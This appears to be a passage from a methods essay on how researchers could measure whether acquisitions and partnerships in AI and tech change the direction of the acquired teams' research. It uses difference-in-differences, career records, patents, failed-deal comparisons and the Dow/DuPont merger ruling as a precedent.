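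Career records show which staff stayed after an acquisition. Ederer and colleagues used public CVs, mostly from LinkedIn, and could reliably identify the acquired company in 487 of 932 deals. After three years, acquired staff were less likely to have stayed than people who had joined the buyer directly, with gaps ranging from 19 percentage points at Cisco to 53 at Facebook. Much of the staff loss after these deals therefore goes beyond ordinary turnover.

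Job titles are less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both give many employees the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't indicate what they work on. Papers can show what a researcher works on, but may give the wrong date for a move between employers. Jurowetzki and colleagues assigned each researcher to the institution named on most of that year's papers, so someone who moved in March could still appear under the old employer in December. Anyone who stopped publishing after the move would disappear from the data.

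Model releases are the natural place to look for the effects of contract terms. If a contract caps the computing power a company may use, the computing power used to train its models should stay below the cap, then rise sharply once the cap is lifted. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data of several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into training, so they can detect the effect of a cap more easily than a change in design.

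Citations can supplement these sources. The buyer's own citations of the work are a sign of its effort, as in the study by de Barsy and Gautier, and outside citations are a sign that the work still has value.

### Comparing teams before and after

To estimate how much one kind of work would have fallen without a deal, difference-in-differences uses teams that no company bought:

effect = (acquired teams after − acquired teams before) − (comparison teams after − comparison teams before)

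Suppose work that overlaps with the buyer's falls from 40% to 15% of acquired teams' papers. At similar teams outside any deal, the same topics fall from 38% to 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired teams | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
| Comparison teams | 38% | 30% | −8 points |
| Estimated effect of the deals | | | −17 points |

Overlapping work fell to 15% of the acquired teams' papers, but the comparison implies that it would have fallen only to 32% without the deals.

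A study needs paper counts as well as the share of the acquired teams' papers that overlap with the buyer's work, because the share alone cannot show whether the buyer ended the overlapping work or reassigned the people doing it. For example, the acquired teams might write 200 papers before the deals, 80 of them overlapping. If they write 21 overlapping papers and still 120 others afterwards, that suggests projects ended and their staff left or stopped publishing. If they write 30 overlapping papers and 170 others, that suggests the same people changed topic. The overlapping share falls from 40% to about 15% in both cases.

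The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deals. Nobody can observe that, but a study can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If acquired teams' overlapping work had already been falling by five points a year while the comparison teams' was steady, much of the later fall might have happened anyway. A model that estimates the gap separately for each year makes this visible:

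yᵢₜ = γᵢ + λₜ + Σ τₛ × dᵢₜₛ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the overlapping share of team i's papers in year t.
- γᵢ is the team's usual level, and λₜ is the change that year common to all teams.
- dᵢₜₛ is 1 if year t falls s years after the team's deal (or before it, if s is negative) and 0 otherwise.
- τₛ is the estimated gap s years from the deal, measured against a chosen year before it.
- εᵢₜ is everything else.

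If the trends were equal, τ should be close to zero in each year before the deal. Ederer and colleagues used this kind of model to detect the rise in patenting before acquisitions.

This check conflicts with one of the signatures. A start-up that plans to sell itself should drift towards the buyer before the deal, and that drift makes the comparison look invalid. To study planned sales, researchers would need to begin the comparison much earlier, for instance at the start-up's first funding round. They could then test whether start-ups with good prospects of a sale drift more than others in the same field.

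A deal can also change the returns to research across a whole field. The comparison teams then shift too, and subtracting their change removes the effect from the estimate. Competitors might also take up topics that the buyer has dropped. Suppose the overlapping share of the comparison teams' work would otherwise have fallen to 27%, but stayed at 30% because they took up those topics. If the true effect on the acquired teams was −14 points, the estimate would be −17.

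### Deals at different dates

Standard regression methods can go wrong when deals happen in different years, because they partly rely on comparing teams bought later with teams bought earlier. Suppose each deal cuts a team's overlapping work by 10 points a year for three years. One company buys team A at the start of 2023, and another buys team B at the start of 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, B's overlapping work falls by 10 points, but so does A's. Comparing the two would suggest that B's deal had no effect.

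Callaway and Sant'Anna, and separately Sun and Abraham, published estimators in 2021 that avoid this problem by excluding already acquired teams from the comparison group. The choice of estimator made almost no difference for Ederer and colleagues, because hundreds of patent classes in their data had no acquisitions. It would matter more in AI, where nearly all large laboratories have some kind of deal. One solution is to compare acquired companies with ones that were acquired later, as Verginer and colleagues did.

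Several deals can also affect the same team or field. In the patent data, more than 40% of purchases had another in the same class in the same calendar year. Ederer and colleagues note that there is no established way to handle this. They began with the first purchase in each class and then grouped the classes by how many more followed. The same problem arises with a laboratory such as Anthropic, which took money from Google and Amazon in the same year.

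### Silence and stopping

The most serious confusion is between a company that has stopped doing a line of research and one that has only stopped publishing it. In the example above, the acquired teams published 80 overlapping papers before the deals and 21 afterwards. The buyers may have ended most of the projects, or they may have continued them all and withheld almost three-quarters of the papers because the topic was commercially sensitive. Either way, the published record and the estimate of −17 points would be the same. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is correct.

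Companies have become less open about their research without ending it. Meta clearly did the research needed to build its main Llama 4 model, but according to Stanford (2025), the company did not publish a technical report on it. Among the six companies scored every year in Stanford's ranking of AI companies by transparency, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

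Publication records also contain little evidence about many AI start-ups. John Ioannidis and colleagues found that more than half of 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of more than $1 billion had never led a paper, as 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had led five or more papers. If two of those eight left, the company's published topics could change noticeably while thousands of colleagues continued the same work. The count excludes blog posts and code, which many AI companies now use to release their work, so it understates how much research they release.

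Outside evaluators cannot always provide the missing information. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what these evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Combining sources can often tell silence from stopping.

| What happened | Papers on the topic | The specialists | Job advertisements | Later products and patents |
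|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work stopped | Fall after a delay | Leave or change field | Stop asking for the skill | Show no sign of the method |
| The work became secret | Fall, perhaps quickly | Stay, and publish little | Still ask for the skill | Use the method |
| The work moved elsewhere | Reappear under another employer | Leave together or within months | Stop at the buyer and start elsewhere | Appear at the new employer |
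| The buyer only delayed publication | Fall, then recover | Stay | Still ask for the skill | May appear before the papers |

Where the specialists now work is probably the most informative evidence. If eight of a start-up's ten interpretability researchers are still with the buyer and it keeps advertising for more, the work has probably not stopped, even if few papers appear. If all ten have left and two of them publish on the same subject from a new company, the buyer has probably ended or lost the work, but it continues elsewhere.

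Papers published in the first year after a deal often describe work finished before it, so they are weak evidence that a project survived. In a study that stops after a year, a long delay would look like the end of a project. Patent applications can help correct some of these mistakes later, because the US patent office normally publishes them 18 months after filing.

Another approach is to compare topics within the same team, as Bena and colleagues compared groups of inventors within the same company. If a new owner makes it harder to publish anything, papers on overlapping topics and other topics should fall at a similar rate. If overlapping papers fall by 74% and the others hold steady, a general restriction on publishing cannot be the reason. The owner could still be withholding only the papers that would help competitors, which are likely to be the overlapping ones. The comparison therefore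 rules out one explanation, but staff and hiring data are still needed.

Some cases will remain undecided. A researcher may switch to quite different work while keeping the same employer and a vague job title, and publish nothing. Only internal records or the researcher's own account would show the change.

### Too few deals and shared shocks

The study that established killer acquisitions in the drug industry followed thousands of drug projects. AI has far fewer suitable cases, because an acquired company must have published enough before the deal for its research direction to be measured. Çavuş counted 15 companies in AI-related markets among those the five largest technology firms bought in 2025, and some of the 15 had probably published little or nothing.

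To study a single deal, researchers can compare the change in the acquired team's research output with the changes at similar teams. With 19 similar teams, the acquired team would show the largest fall of the 20 about 5% of the time even if the deal had no effect. That false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test chosen in advance, but someone who tried five mechanisms on four data sources would run 20 tests and could expect one false alarm. Researchers can guard against this by naming the topics, dates and expected direction before testing.

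Pooling deals gives more statistical power but can mix opposite effects. If one acquisition raises interpretability's share of a team's work by 20 percentage points and another lowers it by 20, the average effect is zero. Researchers should pool deals only if the theory predicts the same change for each.

Shared shocks such as ChatGPT's release are harder to correct for statistically. Difference-in-differences removes a shock that affects both groups equally, but investors chose laboratories that already specialised in language models, and those had the most reason to respond to ChatGPT. Later contract amendments, such as Microsoft and OpenAI's in October 2025, offer a better test because they do not coincide with that shock. But the partners may have amended the contract because their plans had already changed.

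### Deals that nearly happened

A company whose sale fell through is a better comparison for an acquired company than one that nobody tried to buy, because a buyer once found it equally attractive. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, studied how belonging to a conglomerate, a company with several distinct businesses, affects research by comparing targets of completed friendly mergers with targets of failed ones. He read news reports about each failed merger and kept only those that failed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as deals that collapsed around the stock market crash of 1987.

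After a completed merger, the novelty of the target's research fell by about 60% compared with targets whose mergers failed. Seru measured novelty by how often later patents cited the target's patents, so the result concerns the influence of the research more than its topic. Only targets that joined a conglomerate showed this fall. This is evidence against the explanation that a failed sale frightens managers into working harder, since that should have produced a gap in other mergers too.

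Inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went ahead. The difference came mainly from those who stayed, whose average impact fell by more than half. Seru also found that conglomerates formed more alliances and joint ventures after these purchases, and that about 40% of the fall occurred where they did so. Some novel research may therefore have moved to partnerships instead of disappearing, and a count of the target's own patents would not include it.

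Koh, Wang and You (2020) found a similar fall among acquired targets compared with targets of withdrawn deals. But they found that conglomerates innovate more productively than companies with a single business, so a weaker target does not show that the combined company does worse. On direction, an earlier version of the patent-wording study, *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* (2021), found that targets' patents became 29–47% more specific to the buyer's after completed mergers and did not change after failed ones.

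Failed deals are an imperfect comparison. In the later version of that study, targets in withdrawn deals averaged 81% of the buyer's size, compared with 27% across all the deals, and their inventors had less in common with the buyer.

An attempted acquisition can also change the bidder's research even if the deal fails. *Learning from Peers' Private Information* (Afrin, 2022) found that bidders innovated more after a failed deal, especially when they had more opportunity to learn from the target's private information during negotiations. *Innovation Specificity* (Garfinkel and Khetan, 2023) found that bidders who failed to buy companies strong in production methods then patented more such methods themselves. Failed bidders are therefore a poor guide to what a successful buyer would have done if it had never approached the target.

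AI and the chip industry have several near misses, but few would meet Seru's standard.

| Near miss | Why it ended | Problem as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP, 2018 | China did not approve the deal | NXP made chips mainly for cars and industry |
| Nvidia and Arm, 2022 | Competition authorities objected | Part of the objection concerned innovation, and Arm was no start-up |
| Meta and the chip start-up FuriosaAI, 2025 | FuriosaAI refused, reportedly after a disagreement over strategy | The reason may involve its research plans |
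| OpenAI and Windsurf, 2025 | The agreement lapsed | Google hired Windsurf's leaders almost at once |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, 2026 | Goodfire reportedly saw more value in staying separate | Goodfire then placed researchers at OpenAI |

Qualcomm's $44 billion bid for NXP failed for the kind of outside reason Seru wanted, but it has little bearing on AI laboratories. Goodfire and FuriosaAI are much closer to the subject, but they may have refused to sell because they were confident in their own research. If so, they would have developed differently from start-ups that agreed to sell.

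Another obstacle is the small number of abandoned AI deals. Bena and colleagues had 5,105 completed deals and 299 withdrawn ones in which both companies had recently filed patents. At the same ratio, there would be about one withdrawn deal for every 15 purchases of AI companies. Private companies also rarely announce talks that fail, so the known cases are those that journalists discovered. For now, abandoned deals can support individual case studies in AI but not a statistical comparison like Seru's.

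### The Dow and DuPont precedent

Competition authorities can see evidence that outside researchers cannot. In March 2017 the European Commission ruled on the merger of Dow and DuPont, two chemical companies that developed pesticides. The Commission examined their lines of research as well as their products on sale. A line of research meant the scientists, patents and other resources that a company devoted to a particular discovery target. The Commission used citations to compare the strength of the companies' patents, and read internal documents about their research plans.

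The Commission found that only five companies worldwide took pesticides from discovery to sale. It concluded that the merged company would have reason to drop, delay or redirect overlapping research, and would spend less on innovation overall. It approved the merger only after DuPont agreed to sell a large part of its pesticide business, including most of the research organisation behind it.

The decision is a precedent for examining research direction directly, including projects years away from a product. But the Commission was predicting the effects of the original merger, and because DuPont's research organisation was sold, nobody can check that prediction. An authority reviewing an AI deal could ask for equivalent records, such as lists of projects with the number of researchers and chips assigned to each. The same records from a year after the deal would largely settle whether a project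 that no longer publishes has stopped.

### The closest tests in AI

No published study appears to have applied these tests to the direction of research after AI acquisitions or partnerships. The closest is Jurowetzki and colleagues' study of researchers who moved from universities to companies. They gave each researcher who stayed at a university an artificial moving date, matched to a similar researcher who left, so that they could compare both before and after the move. A study of licence-and-hire deals could do the same for similar researchers at other start-ups.

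Other studies supply parts of the method. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) measures how close university and company research are in content, and Jin and colleagues used business descriptions to measure how similar start-ups were to one another. Neither study compares an AI laboratory's research before and after a deal. Gnewuch and Ruas identified industry funding through companies listed on stock exchanges, which left out OpenAI, so their data could not show how its partnership with Microsoft affected its papers.
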